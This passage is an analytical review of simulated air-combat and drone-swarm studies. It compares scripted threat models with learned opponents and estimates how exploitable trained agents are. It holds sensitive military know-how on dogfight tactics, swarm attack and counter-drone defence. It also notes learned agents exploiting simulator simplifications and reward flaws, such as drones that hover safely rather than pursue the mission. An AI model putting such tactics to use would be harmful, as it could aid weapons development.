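Pope and colleagues suspect that their own training caused the early break-off, because they had raised the aircraft's health to ten times its normal value. With a health of 10, a perfect pass at 740 knots removes only a tenth of the target's health, so good position for the next exchange matters more than a few extra hits in this one, but in the tournament there was often no next exchange. They also didn't give the agent the opponent's health as an input or reward it for reducing that health to zero, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go.

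A practice setting that made sense for learning to dogfight thus left the finished agent with a specific weakness, which the in-house tests missed and an outside opponent exposed within 20 fights.

### The match with Banger

Heron's agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, known only by the call sign Banger. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the opponent's position and distance. They fought five times, from neutral starts at different altitudes.

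The agent did not learn during the match, according to DIGIT, but the pilot, Banger, could. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and knew what to expect, but lost the first four fights quickly, mostly at or soon after the merge. "The standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working," the pilot said before the fifth, as quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

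For the last fight Banger gave up on those standard things. The pilot turned hard out of the plane in which the agent was manoeuvring, opened the distance, pulled 9 g and dived to drag the agent towards the ground. For a few seconds the agent couldn't get its nose low enough to shoot. Then it worked its way in behind the F-16 and killed it from just inside 3,000 feet. Over the five fights the agent had 15 valid gun shots and Banger had none, by The War Zone's count. (Scharre (2023), in *AI’s Inhuman Advantage*, gives the score of the match itself as 15–0, which appears to be the number of shots.)

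The change of tactics kept Banger alive longer and forced Falco to win another way. Darcey pointed to such fights as evidence that Falco could fight an ordinary dogfight when an opponent refused the head-on pass.

PHANG-MAN beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0 in a separate match. In the conference version of their paper, Pope and colleagues describe PHANG-MAN as one of four agents to win such a match. Only the four finalists had the chance to play one, so apparently all of them beat the pilot. Yet one finalist crashed three times that same day, according to the Center for Public Integrity. If an agent that crashed that often could still beat an expert, the conditions of the match probably explain a good part of the result.

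### What the simulation left out

Each agent received the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. Real aircraft never have such information, and an aim that has to stay within one degree depends on it heavily. The omissions went further, though, and several of them favoured the head-on attack:

- *Gunnery.* Pointing the nose at the target was enough. A real pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target, because shells take time to arrive.
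- *Collision.* Pope and colleagues list gun damage and flying too low as the two ways to lose, and do not mention hitting the other aircraft. Heron's agent sometimes passed within 100 feet of its opponent.
- *Debris.* A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range is liable to fly through the wreckage and lose an engine.
- *Training rules.* Pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart in practice. In the simulator, 500 feet was the distance at which damage peaked.

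The lack of g-forces in the simulation helped Banger, the human pilot, because a long turn at 9 g would have exhausted him in a real cockpit.

The trials can't settle whether the head-on attack was a simulator exploit. It clearly depended on simplifications, and Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said after the match that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact". But to be an exploit, the attack would also have to fail in reality. A ban in training doesn't prove that a shot would miss in war, and an uncrewed aircraft could accept a risk of collision that a pilot would not. The tactic would lose much of its value at a safer distance. Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets* reports that when an AI-flown F-16 later met a crewed one in live nose-to-nose passes, they came no closer than about 2,000 feet. Under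 the rule used in the trials, a pass broken off at that distance would have dealt only 16 per cent of the full damage.

The scoring also encouraged risk-taking. Bell said that if the agent estimated a 51 per cent chance of a kill at a neutral merge, it would take it. That makes sense when the next fight starts with a new aircraft, but if the other 49 per cent means being shot down, a pilot who accepted these odds five times would survive all five about 3 per cent of the time. Bell added that Heron could make the agent value its own safety more. In a newer contest, held in May 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) hosted two companies' agents in virtual four-against-four missions and judged how well they could carry out the mission with minimal losses.

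### Relative strength and worst-case weakness

Heron's 16–4 win is good evidence that its agent was stronger than PHANG-MAN from neutral starts in this simulator. If the two had been equally strong, Heron would have won 16 or more out of 20 only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The size of the gap is less certain, since a true win rate from about 56 to 94 per cent would fit the result.

Five fights are weaker evidence, because a 5–0 score alone can't rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, that the pilot would have won as many as 45 per cent of further fights. The shot count of 15 to none makes that unlikely, but Banger was also changing tactics during the match, so the best guide to what might have followed is the last fight alone.

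DARPA's claims grew stronger over time. On the day, Javorsek attached "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" to the result, as Fortune (2020) reported. Seven months later, in the conference slides *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, Javorsek (2021) called it "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary that has it. A guns-only duel with perfect information can't support a conclusion that broad, even if it turns out to be true.

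For a red team, the trials revealed most about the agents that lost. Heron's agent, the champion, won 80 per cent of its even duels with PHANG-MAN, so the best estimate is that PHANG-MAN's exploitability is at least 0.3, and Pope and colleagues could explain why it lost. PHANG-MAN's 20 per cent win rate puts no useful lower bound on the exploitability of Heron's agent. The tournament therefore revealed least about the weaknesses of the agent that a buyer would be most likely to put into service.

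Pope and colleagues report that whenever PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could generally gain and keep a better position than Heron's agent. Darcey's account of the fights that went beyond the merge is more favorable to Heron. A tester could settle the matter by freezing Heron's agent and training a new red agent against it that earns no reward for damage in the first pass, only for surviving it and winning afterwards.

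## Scripted and learned opponents compared in military simulators

The AlphaDogfight teams practised against both scripted and learned opponents, so the trials can't show which kind exposed more weaknesses. Several simulator studies come closer to comparing the two, but how much they prove depends on the quality of the script. A script in an academic paper can be far simpler than a threat model based on intelligence about a real enemy.

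### From intelligence to rules

A *doctrine-based threat model* is a scripted opponent that represents a particular enemy. Building one takes intelligence on the enemy's equipment and tactics. In a framework such as AFSIM, an analyst enters estimates of how tightly the enemy's fighter turns, how far its radar reaches and how far its missile flies as settings for the aircraft's mover, sensors and weapons. The analyst writes what the enemy teaches its pilots, such as when to fire and when to turn for home, as rules for the processor that controls the aircraft's behaviour.

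Suppose the enemy's manual has pilots fire at 60 kilometres, guide the missile until its own radar takes over, and then turn away. Each instruction becomes a rule with a condition that the program can check. But the program also needs a rule for what the pilot does if the aircraft's radar loses the target at 62 kilometres. The manual may not cover that case, so the analyst has to ask an expert or guess.

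Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) built *BVR Gym*, a small public example for combat beyond visual range. The performance of real long-range missiles is secret, so they modelled theirs on open estimates for the American AIM-120. The simulated missile accelerates to about Mach 4, climbs into thinner air to extend its range, and then steers to intercept the target. The enemy aircraft follows a behaviour tree that prioritises evading missiles over attacking.

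When blue loses to a scripted opponent, an engineer can find the rule that beat it and the estimate behind that rule. If new intelligence changes the estimate of a missile's range, an analyst changes a number in the script, whereas a learned opponent would probably need retraining. Scripts also make tests easier to repeat. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr et al., 2025) trained policies against both scripts and learned opponents, but compared its fighting policies mainly against the scripts because those behaved most consistently.

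Most importantly, a threat model represents a real enemy, so a loss to it is a warning about that enemy if the intelligence is right. The intelligence is hard to check for long-range combat because, as Scukins and colleagues note, such fights are rarely observed and have left little historical data.

The scripted opponent of Selmonaj and colleagues has no such link to an enemy. Each red aircraft picks the nearest blue one, works out whether it lies to the left or the right, and sets its heading to

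new heading = old heading + s · r · α,

where α is the angle between red's nose and the target, s is +1 or −1 depending on the side, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. On average, each decision asks for half of the remaining turn. Red becomes more likely to fire as its nose comes round, and it occasionally flees at random so that it doesn't get stuck circling. A pair of blue aircraft could probably exploit this by sending one in close to draw red's nose while the other attacks from behind. Beating such an opponent says little about how blue would do against a careful threat model.

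### Learned rules for the X-31

Researchers let both sides learn long before neural networks became dominant in the field. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Smith, Dike and colleagues worked on manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental fighter that could deflect its engine exhaust to keep manoeuvring after its wings had stalled. Doctrine for ordinary fighters offered little guidance on fighting in such an aircraft.

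The team used a *learning classifier system*, whose policy is a list of if–then rules, much like a script. Rules that lead to good results gain strength, and a genetic algorithm makes new rules by recombining and altering strong ones. In *Classifier Systems in Combat* (2000), the opponent learned too, so each side had to keep adapting to the other, which produced new manoeuvres.

Selmonaj and colleagues class this work as a hybrid. The goal was to find new maneuvers, as the title of a later paper, *Discovering Novel Fighter Combat Maneuvers* (2002), shows, so the work is better evidence of what two learning sides can find than of how often a learned opponent beats a scripted one. The rules also had a practical advantage over a neural network, since an analyst could in principle read a successful rule and copy it into a threat model.

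### Trained on a script, tested against learners

An ideal comparison would train one agent against scripts and another against learned opponents, with equal training, and then test both against scripts and learners that neither had met. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports part of this comparison, using simulated duels between F-16s within visual range. Each aircraft could shoot down anything that entered a cone reaching 3 kilometres ahead.

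The opponent pool at first contained only a script for flying straight and level. The first generation of the agent learned to beat that script and joined the pool. Each later generation started with a fresh network and trained against the whole pool by fictitious self-play. The table gives the share of 64 fights that the agent in each row won.

| | against the script | against 1st generation | against 2nd generation |
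|---|---|---|---|
| 1st generation | 86% | – | – |
| 2nd generation | 95% | 88% | – |
| 3rd generation | 94% | 78% | 84% |

The first generation looked strong against the script, the only opponent it had faced, but the second generation beat it in 56 of 64 fights. If the starting positions were even, the first generation's exploitability was an estimated 0.375 or more. Testing it only against the script would have missed this weakness.

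The third generation did slightly worse than the second against both older opponents. Chai and colleagues point out that an agent trained against a whole pool may give up some wins against one member to do better overall. The gaps were one and six fights out of 64, so chance could also explain them.

The study's weak point is its scripted opponent, a target that never turns. It is no better as a threat model than Zombie, the simplest of the AlphaDogfight opponents. A competent scripted enemy might also have exposed the first generation's weaknesses, so the result shows what a very poor script misses but not what a good one would miss.

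Other studies also suggest that success against a fixed opponent can be misleading. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), one version of the agent trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty and reached a high win rate during training, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting to a single strategy. Tang and colleagues likewise warn that policies trained on scripts often generalise poorly.

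### Win rates that measure the autopilot

*BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for long-range combat, pits two learned policies and a rule-based controller against the same fixed, rule-based opponent. Each flew 960 fights in each of five types of aircraft. On average, the learned policy trained only in the F-16 won 47 per cent of its fights, the one trained in all five types won 55 per cent, and the rule-based controller won 20 per cent.

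This comparison shows only a higher win rate. It does not explain which tactics made the difference, and the learned policies had trained against the same opponent they faced in the test. The results also come from an archived experiment, and too little of its data survives to compare algorithms across several training runs.

*BVR Sim* also reports a result more useful to a tester. Its policies chose tactical commands, which a lower-level controller turned into flight. Without further training, the F-16 policy won 45.5 per cent of its fights in the other four aircraft when each had control settings suited to its type, but only 13.2 per cent when they all used the F-16's settings.

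Chai and colleagues' third-generation agent won 94 per cent of fights against the straight-flying script when it used a learned flight controller, but a version with a conventional controller won only 58 per cent. A fair comparison between a script and a learned opponent therefore requires the same controller for both. Otherwise, a learned red may beat blue because it holds a turn more accurately, and the tester may mistake this for a new tactic.

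### From scripts to a league

Selmonaj and colleagues, a Swiss group, trained teams of aircraft in stages. Their first simulator was two-dimensional and gave both sides perfect information. The fighting policy went through five levels of opposition:

1. Aircraft that stay in one place.
2. Aircraft that move and fire at random.
3. The scripted opponent that turns towards the nearest target.
4. A frozen copy of the policy from level 3.
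5. A mixture of the policies from the earlier levels.

The level-5 policy beat the level-4 policy, even though the level-4 policy carried more ammunition. The level-5 policy had also had more training, so the mixture of opponents may not account for all of the gain.

A second policy allows a more direct comparison. It was trained only to escape, first from the script and then from the level-5 fighting policy. It usually survived until close to the time limit against the script, but its average survival time was shorter against the learned fighters, although it still escaped in over half of the engagements with up to three aircraft a side. The learned opponent was a harder test of evasion than the script, even after the escape policy had trained against it.

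The group then moved to three dimensions and realistic flight physics in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agents trained first against a simple scripted aircraft, then through self-play, and then in what the paper calls league play, in which each opponent flew one of the self-play policies for attacking, engaging or defending. This league was much simpler than AlphaStar's because it had no agents devoted to finding weaknesses in the others.

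In duels between attack policies, the league-trained F-16 won 64 per cent of fights against its self-play predecessor and lost 15 per cent. The slower A-4 won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent, and the remaining fights were draws. Counting a draw as half a win, the league policies scored about 0.75 and 0.69, so the self-play policies had an exploitability of at least 0.25 and 0.19. This bound holds even if the improvement came entirely from extra training. Nobody trained a new attacker against the league policies, so they may be just as exploitable.

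The paper also trained a "commander" that told each aircraft when to attack, engage or defend. Its teams won 90 per cent of three-against-three fights and 83 per cent of ten-against-ten fights. The opposing aircraft also used learned manoeuvres, but chose between them at random, with attack the most likely. The win rates therefore show that choosing sensibly beats choosing at random, which is a weak test for a team meant to represent an enemy. The paper reports little about the commander's tactics beyond how often it chose each option.

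### What the learned agents did

In some of these studies, the researchers also watched the fights. Chai and colleagues reported the clearest new tactic. When the first two generations met the straight-flying script head-on, they made a long detour around its weapon cone and attacked from behind. The third generation flew just past the edge of the cone and won in the least time. An agent that had trained against other learners therefore beat the script faster than the agent that had trained only against the script. Third-generation agents also broke off a losing spiral to evade, which the straight-flying script could not do.

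Selmonaj and colleagues found that their agents sometimes destroyed friendly aircraft, even though they lost reward for it. When the researchers also penalised the victim in one experiment, friendly kills fell, but draws increased and the team did worse overall, so accepting some risk to its own side had made the team more effective. Few analysts would write this tactic into a threat model. A crewed air force would be unlikely to teach it, but a commander of cheap drones might, and a red team that relies on doctrine for crewed aircraft would not prepare blue for it.

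Some of the same agents flew away when their side had many more aircraft than the enemy, even under the policy for fighting. Selmonaj and colleagues suspect that the agents had trained too little in lopsided fights. In other tests, most of the remaining losses came when an agent and its opponent pointed straight at each other and fired at the same time, with equal chances of a kill. A scripted opponent that always turns towards the nearest target makes such meetings likely, and the agents had not learned to avoid them.

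In *BVR Gym*, training the agent mainly changed how the scripted enemy behaved. Each side had two missiles, and early in training the enemy regularly shot the agent down with its first. As the agent got better at dodging that missile, the enemy fired its second more often. After training, the agent won more fights than it lost. A learned opponent can therefore help test the threat model itself, because it triggers rules in the script that weaker opponents seldom trigger.

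In separate exercises, the agent knew where the missile had been launched but not where the missile was. It learned to dive into denser air, which slows a missile, and to fly away from the launch point, as pilots do in training. The match with pilots' tactics is reassuring about the missile model, but it also means that an analyst could have scripted the tactic without any learning.

Scukins and colleagues simplified the duel to save computing time. Both aircraft started from the same positions every time, the agent made a decision only every ten seconds, and the program fired its missiles automatically. With the same start and a known script, the agent may have learned to win one particular fight. It also couldn't learn when to shoot, which they describe as one of the crucial decisions in air combat. Nobody tested the agent against another learner.

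### The Brazilian pilots' review

Dantas and colleagues used the Brazilian Air Force's Aerospace Simulation Environment (ASA), which models radars, warning receivers, datalinks and missiles. They connected it to standard learning software through a library called AsaGym. In one version of their two-against-two fight, only the blue leader learned, while its wingman and both enemies followed rules written by experts. In the other, both blue aircraft shared a learned policy.

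Air force pilots then watched recordings of the trained agents. They recognised tactics from their own training, including mutual support, coordinated manoeuvres and changes of target, although nobody had programmed the agents to cooperate. In early trials with a separate reward for each aircraft, the agents had pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered.

The pilots' review makes it less likely that the agents were winning through nonsensical behavior, but it is weak evidence that learning added anything. The pilots judged the recordings by eye, and the study reports no matching review of scripted aircraft, which may also have looked competent. Dantas and colleagues report rewards and the length of fights rather than win rates. A short fight is hard to interpret because each fight ended as soon as an aircraft on either side went down. They suggest self-play against adaptive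 opponents as a next step.

### Equal forces, perfect information and closed code

The survey by Pierron and Lahire shows that these gaps are common. Many of the studies it covers use equal numbers of identical aircraft, which is convenient for self-play because one policy can control both sides. A real threat model usually represents a different aircraft with different missiles, often in different numbers. The Swiss group mixed F-16s with A-4s, but put both types on each side.

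Even when a simulator models radar, agents may not need it to find the enemy. In work on WUKONG, a closed Chinese simulator, agents see the opponent perfectly and use radar only to lock on and guide missiles. Neither a scripted nor a learned opponent therefore gains anything by hiding in a radar's blind spot, the sort of tactic a tester would want a learned opponent to look for in long-range combat. Pierron and Lahire add that many studies assume perfect communication within a team, so the agents never face jamming or radio silence.

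Of the 22 studies that Dantas and colleagues compare, only eight are listed as using self-play, and just six have public code. Without the code, an outsider can't freeze a published agent and train a new attacker against it, as was done to expose weaknesses in KataGo. It is also hard to run one group's learned opponent against another group's script. Dantas and colleagues could not compare their own agents directly with earlier ones because those ran on different and mostly closed simulators. AsaGym is public, but the ASA simulator is also restricted.

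### Putting a learned node in a scripted tree

A tester can combine scripted and learned behaviour in one opponent. Dantas and colleagues trained a fighter with one learned node, for engaging the enemy, in an otherwise scripted behaviour tree. They wanted to keep the system open to inspection, and they flew the hybrid on the blue side. On the red side, the same design would keep most of a threat model's link to a known enemy. If a hybrid red won, the analyst would know which part of its behaviour came from doctrine and which from training.

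The design would also let a tester measure how many wins the learned node adds, by putting the scripted node back and repeating the fights from the same starting positions. Everything else, including the flight controller, would stay the same. Dantas and colleagues instead compared four learning algorithms with one another.

The drawback of a hybrid opponent is that it can search only part of the possible behaviour. Its wins are still full evidence of a weakness in blue, but its failures are even weaker evidence that blue has none than an unrestricted learner's failures, because exploiting a weakness may require a move that the scripted branches rule out.

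AsaGym restricts the learned opponent further, because it ends a training fight whenever a scripted node with higher priority takes over. A learned red's training in this set-up would not cover what happens after its threat reaction begins, so it couldn't learn to prepare for that moment. The scripted reaction would remain as predictable as before, and blue could learn to trigger it with an early missile.

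In KTAB, a design described by Pierron and Lahire, rules propose a set of possible manoeuvres and a learned network picks one. An analyst could limit the set to manoeuvres the enemy is known to use and let training find the most damaging sequence. But such an opponent could never invent a manoeuvre outside the set, whereas the X-31 work set out to discover new ones.

A network trained by imitation can also fill a node. Dantas and colleagues trained networks on 30 recordings of a pilot performing a pop-up attack, in which an aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives on a ground target. The best network accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in the pilot's control inputs when it had full information about the aircraft's motion, and 67 per cent when it had only the readings that instruments report directly. A red node could be trained in the same way on recordings of pilots who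 have learned to fly like the enemy. However, the 30 recordings show one pilot repeating a manoeuvre from one starting point, and a network trained on such a narrow sample would copy that pilot's habits along with the doctrine.

It makes sense for a red team to try a scripted opponent first, then a hybrid, and an unrestricted learner last. If the hybrid wins where the script failed, an enemy could beat blue by changing one decision while keeping its known equipment and most of its doctrine. Blue's developers would find that hard to dismiss. If only an unrestricted learner wins, the simulated blue still has a weakness, but the tester must check whether the simulator is right and whether any real enemy could fly that way.

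## Learned opponents in drone swarm and counter-drone simulations

The largest fights in the air-combat studies had ten aircraft a side. Drones are cheap enough to attack or defend in much greater numbers, so a red team testing a drone swarm or a counter-drone system has to train a group of opponents. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several agents in a shared world, makes this possible, but it involves difficulties that don't arise in a duel. Methods in public studies handle these difficulties fairly well for teams of up to about four drones. In simulations of larger swarms, the learned opponent is usually missing or weak.

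### What changes when the opponent is a team

Each drone has only a *partial view* of the fight, limited to what its own sensors detect and what reaches it from its teammates. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) distinguishes three causes: noise or an obstacle hides the target, the target is out of range, or the target is in an area the drone can't see into at all.

The number of possible actions also grows exponentially with team size. If each drone has ten possible actions, a team of three has 10³ = 1,000 *joint actions*, one for every combination, and a team of 25 has 10²⁵. No algorithm can try them all. The usual solution is to give every drone a copy of the same policy network, which selects one of ten actions based on that drone's own observations. The drones can then coordinate only through what they observe of one another or send one another.

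A *shared reward* gives every drone on a team the same reward for a joint result, which makes it hard to work out which drones contributed. When one drone catches a target, a teammate that was flying the wrong way is rewarded equally, and training reinforces both drones' actions. Similarly, a reward that comes only at the end of an episode makes it hard to work out which steps contributed. Peng and colleagues used a network to spread such a reward over individual steps, which cut training from 18 million episodes to 2 million in a test with two attackers.

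Freezing blue gives a single red agent in a duel an ordinary learning problem, but each member of a red team still trains beside teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. Researchers usually deal with this by *centralised training with decentralised execution*. PPO and similar algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, alongside the policy to estimate how well things are going. During training, the critic receives the full state of the simulation, including the enemy's exact state, while the policy receives only what its own drone would observe. The policy can then run without the critic after training.

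A red win still counts as evidence if only the critic knew blue's true position and the policy's own observations were realistic.

### Three pursuers with nets

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three pursuers to catch one equally agile evader within ten seconds. Each pursuer had a circular net mounted below it. Each side faced the latest version of its opponent in half of its episodes and older versions, chosen by prioritised fictitious self-play, in the other half. Faster catches counted as better results, and crashes counted as failures.

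They then ran 10,000 simulated episodes for each pairing of several pursuer teams and evaders. The table shows the share of episodes in which the pursuers caught the evader without a crash.

| Pursuers | Scripted evader | Evader trained on scripted pursuers | Evader trained on latest opponent | Evader trained on latest and past opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance law with collision avoidance | 72% | 47% | 65% | 20% |
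| Trained on the scripted evader | 65% | 44% | 23% | 4% |
| Trained on latest opponent | 69% | 63% | 51% | 23% |
| Trained on latest and past opponents | 88% | 91% | 93% | 88% |

Against the scripted evader, the team that had trained on it scored 65 per cent and the team trained by plain self-play scored 69 per cent. Against the evader in the last column, which neither team had met, they scored 4 and 23 per cent. A tester who had only the scripted evader would have rated the two teams nearly equal and missed how badly the first could fail. That team failed mostly because its pursuers crashed or left the arena, which happened in 84 per cent of its episodes against the unfamiliar evader.

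This is better evidence than the fighter studies provide, because the scripted evader here at least steers away from the pursuers and the walls. In the fighter studies, the scripted opponent often flew straight and level.

The mixture of opponents doesn't fully explain the bottom row, though. Gavin and Bronz trained another team on the same kind of mixture but had it send velocity commands to a separate flight controller. That team caught the strongest evader 18 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the team that controlled thrust and rotation directly. The 88 per cent was also measured against the evader that team had trained with, and nobody froze the pursuers and trained a new evader to beat them.

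The arena shaped the tactics as well. The penalty for leaving it was three times the reward for a catch. The pursuers kept clear of the walls, and the evader quickly learned to fly close to them. Gavin and Bronz responded by adding a buffer zone that penalised only the evader. The pursuers then learned to push the evader towards the edge of that zone and catch it as it avoided crossing. They rarely surrounded it, and more often sent one drone ahead while the other two stayed back for a second attempt. An intruder over a real airfield has no invisible edge to avoid, so some of those catches would probably not happen there.

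### How good was the script?

The advantage of a learned opponent depends heavily on the script it replaces, as AgilePE, a one-against-one drone system by Tang and colleagues, shows. Its pursuer tries to keep the evader inside a 60-degree field of view that reaches 3 metres ahead. Against evaders trained by fictitious self-play, three kinds of learned pursuer kept the evader in view 68 to 77 per cent of the time. A simple scripted pursuer, which flies to where it last saw the evader and then turns on the spot to search, did so 6 per cent of the time.

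Most of the learned pursuers' large advantage over the scripted one came from the script being a bad one. It never flew faster than half a metre per second, while the learned evader reached about 3.5 in later flight tests. Tang and colleagues also tried proper guidance laws. The best of them, which steers to keep the target at a steady bearing and can fly forward at up to 3.5 metres per second, kept the same evaders in view 66 per cent of the time, although it had full knowledge of the evader's position and the learned pursuers did not.

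A scripted opponent may also be too weak to reveal differences between good systems. Pursuers trained with the three methods scored 85, 83 and 87 per cent against AgilePE's scripted evader, differences well within the variation between training runs.

### Skills that learned opponents don't preserve

Training against learned opponents can make an agent worse against simple ones. In AgilePE, a crude scripted pursuer kept the evader in view 10 per cent of the time at the start of training. That figure fell to 4 per cent after 2,000 updates of self-play but rose to 12 per cent by the end of training, at about 30,000 updates, leaving the evader worse against this pursuer than when it started.

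*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes training a pursuer to come within 10 centimetres of an evader, over 13 generations of frozen opponents. The pursuer that did best against learned evaders was worse than its closest rival at catching a hovering drone. The program that chose training opponents had given hovering, circling and figure-of-eight targets a single difficulty score. Once the pursuer could catch the moving targets, the whole group counted as easy and hovering targets came up less often. The problem disappeared in three further runs that scored hovering separately.

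A test plan built around learned opponents should keep its scripted threats, including the simplest ones. They take little time to run, and a drone that can intercept an agile evader might unexpectedly struggle with a stationary one.

The two studies differ on which way of choosing training opponents works best. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues scored each method by the lower of its pursuer's and its evader's win rates against the other methods' final policies. Prioritised sampling from a pool scored 0.59, equal sampling 0.40, and training on the latest opponent alone 0.27. From 60 other starting geometries, the scores were lower (0.44, 0.19 and 0.15) but the order was the same. In AgilePE, training on the latest opponent did best on average. The pursuer has to catch the evader in one study and keep watching it in the other. The training procedures also differ, as AgilePE updated both sides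 at once, while the other study kept the opponent's policy fixed during each stage. Each method had only two or three training runs, so it isn't safe to assume that either ranking would hold in a new simulator.

### Learned pairs on real drones

Both groups flew learned pursuers against learned evaders on real quadrotors without further training. The conditions were much less demanding than in tests on full-size aircraft. Each flight took place in a small room without obstacles, where motion-capture cameras tracked both drones, so neither had to find the other with its own sensors.

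In ten crash-free AgilePE flights, the pursuer kept the evader in view 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent in simulations from the same starting positions. The match is less exact than these averages suggest, because results varied much more between flights (a standard deviation of 16 percentage points) than between simulated runs (6 points). The true average in flight could be anywhere from about 52 to 76 per cent. Both real drones were also slower than the simulated ones, the pursuer by 10 per cent and the evader by 16, and the effects of these shortfalls on the score may have partly cancelled out. The simulator leaves out drag, which may explain some of the difference in speed. Tang and colleagues chose this pair of policies after preliminary flights with several, which may also make the result look better than it is.

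At least one tactic carried over from simulation to real flight. In simulation, the evader learned to dash past a slow-turning pursuer and stay behind it. In one of the real flights, it dashed towards the boundary, reversed and came round behind the pursuer.

Sánchez Roncero and colleagues made 42 flights with two 40-gram drones. Their best pursuer caught 17 of 18 evaders that hovered, circled, followed a scripted escape rule or were steered by a person. It caught 10 of 13 learned evaders. The three it missed all used one policy, trained with a rival method, and each of those flights ended with a drone leaving the arena, twice the pursuer and once the evader. There were too few flights to show that the learned evaders were harder to catch.

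The flights revealed a fault in the simulator, which had collisions between the two drones switched off. In simulation, the drones' centres could come within 10 centimetres of each other, but when real drones approach at the same height, their propeller guards can touch before they get that close. The researchers widened the capture distance to 15 centimetres for the flights.

### An attack on a frozen team

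In the studies above, learned opponents mainly serve to train better drones. Ma and colleagues used them as a red team, by freezing a trained team and training attackers against it. The frozen team consisted of two or three "predators" that had to touch between one and four faster "prey" on a two-dimensional map. The attackers controlled the prey, which could see only part of the map, while the predators could see all of it.

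Partial views make the attackers' training lopsided. Suppose that there are three predators and that a prey sees each of them with probability μ, independently. It then sees exactly k of them with probability

C(3, k) · μᵏ · (1 − μ)³⁻ᵏ,

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to pick k predators out of three. With μ = 0.75, it sees all three 42 per cent of the time, two 42 per cent, one 14 per cent, and none less than 2 per cent. A policy gets plenty of practice in the common situations and almost none in the rare ones.

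Ma and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy for each number of visible predators and copied some experience between neighbouring situations, so that a policy for seeing nothing could also learn from moments with one predator in view. They kept the best version of each policy as training went on. With two prey, three predators and μ = 0.75, the predators' success depended heavily on who controlled the prey:

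| Prey | Episodes in which the predators caught prey |
|---|---|
| Scripted, fixed speed, new direction after a collision | 90% |
| Trained by self-play | 92% |
| Trained against the frozen predators, one policy | 78% |
| Separate policies, no copying of experience | 83% |
| Full method | 58% |

Prey trained by self-play were no better than the script at exposing this team's weakness. To expose it, the prey had to train against these particular predators. Averaged over all the tests, the full method cut the predators' performance to between 52 and 59 per cent of its normal level, depending on what limited the prey's view. Training the prey took about 46 minutes with the main algorithm, compared with 32 hours for the predators.

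However, the prey were probably not exploiting the predators' teamwork, because the attack still worked when the prey could not see the predators. In recordings, the prey flee in different directions at top speed to the edge of the map and stay there, which makes sense for the faster side. An analyst could have scripted this tactic, but the script used for comparison was much cruder.

Rule-based predators, however, caught these same prey slightly more often than they caught the scripted ones, 31 per cent of the time against 26, so the attack was not just a generally better way to flee. It evidently exploited a weakness specific to the learned predators, whose networks' internal activity looked quite different when they faced the attackers. Ma and colleagues don't establish whether the weakness lay in coordination or in how each predator chased.

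Five rounds of retraining against the attack did not eliminate it. Switching among several victim policies made almost no difference if the attackers had practised against all of them. If they had practised against only a third of them, the attack lost up to 43 per cent of its effect in one setting, but in a few settings it remained just as effective. A manufacturer that ships the same policy in every drone loses this modest protection.

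### Swarms of 25 drones and more

Self-play did not make Jiang's swarm of 25 drones measurably harder to exploit, although in an earlier version of the experiment the self-play swarm had looked about ten times less exploitable. In that version, the reward penalised drones merely for being within detection range of the air defences, and the drones had no information about where their target was, so they learned to hover at a safe distance for the whole episode. The advantage disappeared once Jiang corrected both faults, which shows that evaluators should check that a system is still attempting its mission before relying on a good exploitability score.

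The rule-based swarm in the same study did far better than any learned one. It heads for the target while steering away from threats and its neighbours, and it completed the mission in every run. The best learned swarm succeeded in 35 per cent of runs with full communications and in 62 per cent when three-quarters of the links failed. A repeat with other random seeds gave 71 and 89 per cent. Nobody knows why losing links helped. These tests used scripted interceptors, which chase the nearest drone they detect. Jiang trained dedicated attackers against only two of the learned swarms, so the rule-based swarm never faced an opponent trained specifically to stop it.

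*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) trained an attacker and a team of defenders against each other and describes the result as a cycle. Flanking attacks force the defenders to spread out, the attacker responds with attacks in tandem, and those force the defenders to concentrate again. When one side stopped learning, the other soon stopped improving. The paper presents the cycle as a useful source of ever-new training tasks.

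Most simulations of defence against swarms let only the defender adapt. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) trained an agent to decide which incoming drone each interceptor system should engage, and compared it with handwritten rules over hundreds of simulated attacks. *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained defenders to surround and herd an attacking swarm, then tested them against a V-shaped formation, two groups arriving from different directions at once, and two groups arriving one after the other. The defenders coped with all three, which suggests they can handle some variation in approach route and timing. However, the researchers chose these patterns, and no attacker searched for one that would defeat the defenders.

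*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) goes a little further by giving its attackers four styles of movement, from weaving to purely random motion. In the run it presents, the defence intercepted all ten attackers. But the component that tracks links between attackers never found any, so this run could not show how well the defence handles attackers that work together.

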